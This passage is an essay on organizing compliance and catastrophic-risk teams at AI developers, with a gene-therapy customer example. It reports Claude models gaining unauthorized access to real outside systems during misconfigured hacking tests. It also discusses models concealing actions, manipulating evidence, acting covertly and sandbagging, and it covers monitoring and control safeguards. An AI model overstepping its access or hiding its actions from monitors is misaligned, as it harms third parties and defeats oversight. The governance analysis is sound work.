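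How much compliance can contribute to managing catastrophic risk depends partly on how hard one thinks AI safety is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers two possibilities. If AI safety mainly needs operational excellence and people who care, he thinks Anthropic could achieve that. If the problems go well beyond this, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Compliance is almost entirely operational excellence, so it could help a lot in the first case but only a little in the second.

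These objections are strong reasons not to let a compliance department decide how dangerous a model is, but they do much less to justify ignoring its records, its staff or its power to put a transaction on hold.

### A biology firm that passes every check

Suppose a gene therapy company in Copenhagen asks a developer to relax the biology safeguards on its newest model. The company has 40 employees and belongs to its founders and a Dutch investment fund. The compliance team approves the account because nobody involved is on any sanctions or export-control list, the payment comes from the company's own Danish account, and no red flag suggests a weapons program.

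The company engineers harmless viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. It wants help changing the viruses so that the immune system doesn't destroy them too early. This is ordinary gene therapy work, but some of the same knowledge could help someone make a dangerous virus harder to stop.

The compliance and risk teams both need to know:

- the company's legal identity and its real owners;
- who will use the model, and where;
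- what the project is, and whether the company is doing it for somebody else.

A false answer about who the client is matters to both compliance and the risk team. If the real client is a military institute in an embargoed country, compliance may have to refuse, and the risk team's estimate was wrong.

The risk team also needs to know how the lab controls dangerous materials, how it protects its accounts, and which safeguards the scientists actually need removed. A sanctions analyst would have no reason to collect these facts. The team then has to work out what these people, or someone who stole their access, could do with this model that they couldn't do without it, a question that no document from the customer can settle.

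The answer depends on the model. OpenAI puts a model in its second biological tier if it can help novices create known threats, and in its third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or carry out the whole process without human intervention. The Danish scientists already know most of what a second-tier model could teach a novice, so giving it to them adds little danger as long as they keep their accounts secure. The main worry is that someone with less training will steal access. A third-tier model would help experts most, so the scientists' own expertise adds to the danger.

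A developer could reasonably give an honest company access to one model but not to the next. The company's sanctions screening result wouldn't change when the developer released an upgrade, but the risk team would have to reassess whether the company should have access.

For the weaker model, the risk team might approve 12 named scientists, relax the safeguards only for work on the harmless viruses, keep logs, and end the approval when a new model arrives. It would also want compliance to report any change of owner. The risk team should in turn tell compliance if the logs show unexpected work for an outside client, since the law may treat the whole company as knowing what one analyst has read.

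### A model that misbehaves in internal use

Customer checks do not help when the developer is the only user. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests, so Anthropic had no customer to screen or payment to trace. The same outside partner built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions.

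Some compliance methods still helped. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and staff noticed the omission only while assembling material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and risks. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity. Anthropic notified the affected parties.

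A sanctions team that had missed a blocked customer would search for similar cases in much the same way, with a quick filter followed by closer review. The first scan also supports a lesson from compliance audits, which is to check whether a search covered all the records before trusting that it found all the problems.

The comparison fails in one respect, because Anthropic used Claude to review the behavior of Claude models, whereas no bank would ask a customer to screen itself. Using Claude was reasonable for a search of that size, and the incidents seem to have come from a misconfigured test more than from an attempt to hide anything. It would be less reassuring if the concern were a model that deliberately concealed its actions. For much more capable models, Anthropic recommends that analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

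Compliance staff could also help limit what a model can access. OpenAI's possible safeguards against a misaligned model include restricting its credentials and internet access, requiring human approval for some actions, and logging everything in a database that nobody can edit. An export team does something similar when it keeps an unlicensed employee away from controlled files. But that team already knows which files the law controls and why, whereas for a model, someone first has to work out which combination of harmless-looking permissions would let it do serious damage.

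After an incident, that person also has to decide what it means. If a model attacked a real system because it mistook the system for a simulation, the developer may only need to isolate its tests better. The same attack could instead be a sign that the model ignores limits when they get in the way of a task. Compliance can make sure that someone investigates and that the model stays offline in the meantime, but it can't determine which explanation is right.

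### What judging catastrophic risk involves

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how different this judgment is from a screening decision. It supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe even if such misalignment existed, and that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. The report also lists ways it could be mistaken, such as models detecting tests more often than Anthropic believes.

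A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such claims combine. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that it could act covertly if it were, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of all three is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.08%. If the next model is much better at acting covertly, and that chance rises from 10% to 80%, the combined chance rises to 0.64%, eight times as high, although nobody has weakened a safeguard. The real probabilities are hard to estimate and may not be independent, since a model that acts covertly may also be better at defeating safeguards.

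In October METR published an outside assessment of this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is like attributing the small result in the calculation above to the 10%, the figure most likely to rise with each new model.

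They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In compliance terms, the company had reached the right conclusion using a check that might not catch errors.

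The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, which an OFAC investigator would not allow a company to do. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A company can establish whether a name is on a sanctions list, even though the list itself can be wrong, but METR's other reviews show that experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research. In November, with much greater access to non-public information, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed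 the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

None of these reviews measured whether a stronger compliance department would have improved Anthropic's judgment. It might have produced more complete records and perhaps a better first search of the transcripts, but it's harder to see how it would have improved an estimate of a model's covert abilities. A useful study would compare several developers' earlier risk assessments with what they later learned, and check whether those with better records and firmer powers to halt work made fewer mistakes. METR has started part of the groundwork with a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

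### Three ways to organize the work

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt a risk-management model common in banking. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and manage its everyday risks. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of both and reports to the board. Schuett argued that this model could close gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management.

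Compliance and catastrophic-risk specialists would both normally belong to the second line, so the model doesn't determine whether they should be one team. A developer has at least three options.

The developer could merge its compliance and catastrophic-risk teams. The Danish company would then fill in one form and deal with one team, and warnings could not get lost between departments. This might suit a small developer with five people doing all of this work. At a larger one, the legal work would probably crowd out the rest, because it has deadlines and penalties, and nobody fines a company for postponing research on sandbagging. If a model misbehaved internally, a merged team made up mostly of lawyers would document the incident well but struggle to explain it.

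A developer could keep its compliance and catastrophic-risk teams separate but have them share customer data. Each team would see the customer's identity, owners, users, stated purpose and past warnings. The risk team wouldn't need passport scans, and compliance wouldn't need the details of unpublished research. Both teams would have to approve any application for relaxed safeguards. This would let each team keep to its own area of expertise, but it would add some delay. It wouldn't address a misbehaving model, which has no customer file, so the two teams would also need a common incident log and an agreed person who can take a model offline.

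Alternatively, compliance could report to a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for both compliance and catastrophic risk. That officer could move staff between the two areas and notice when, for example, a string of suspicious accounts and a newly discovered jailbreak are part of the same problem. But a risk officer's job is to weigh risks against benefits, which sanctions law does not allow, so a sanctions officer who finds a blocked customer must be able to go straight to the chief executive or the board. The safety specialists need a similar route, in case the risk officer comes from finance and treats a catastrophe as just another business risk.

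The published frameworks mostly suggest that separate teams handle compliance and catastrophic risk. The people who can propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework include a chief compliance officer and a separate head of preparedness, but no chief risk officer. Google DeepMind refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" without saying how they relate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has some of a chief risk officer's powers, but the policy doesn't put sanctions or export staff under that officer. These documents describe formal responsibilities, which are weak evidence of how the companies make decisions in practice.

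Separate teams with shared data seem the best choice for most large developers. The teams can start work without a reorganization, and one team's mistake in judgment doesn't automatically become the other's. A developer could add a chief risk officer later if disagreements between the teams kept reaching the chief executive before anyone had looked at both sides. Internal auditors should stay outside any such arrangement so that they can tell the board if the people in charge of risk got it wrong.
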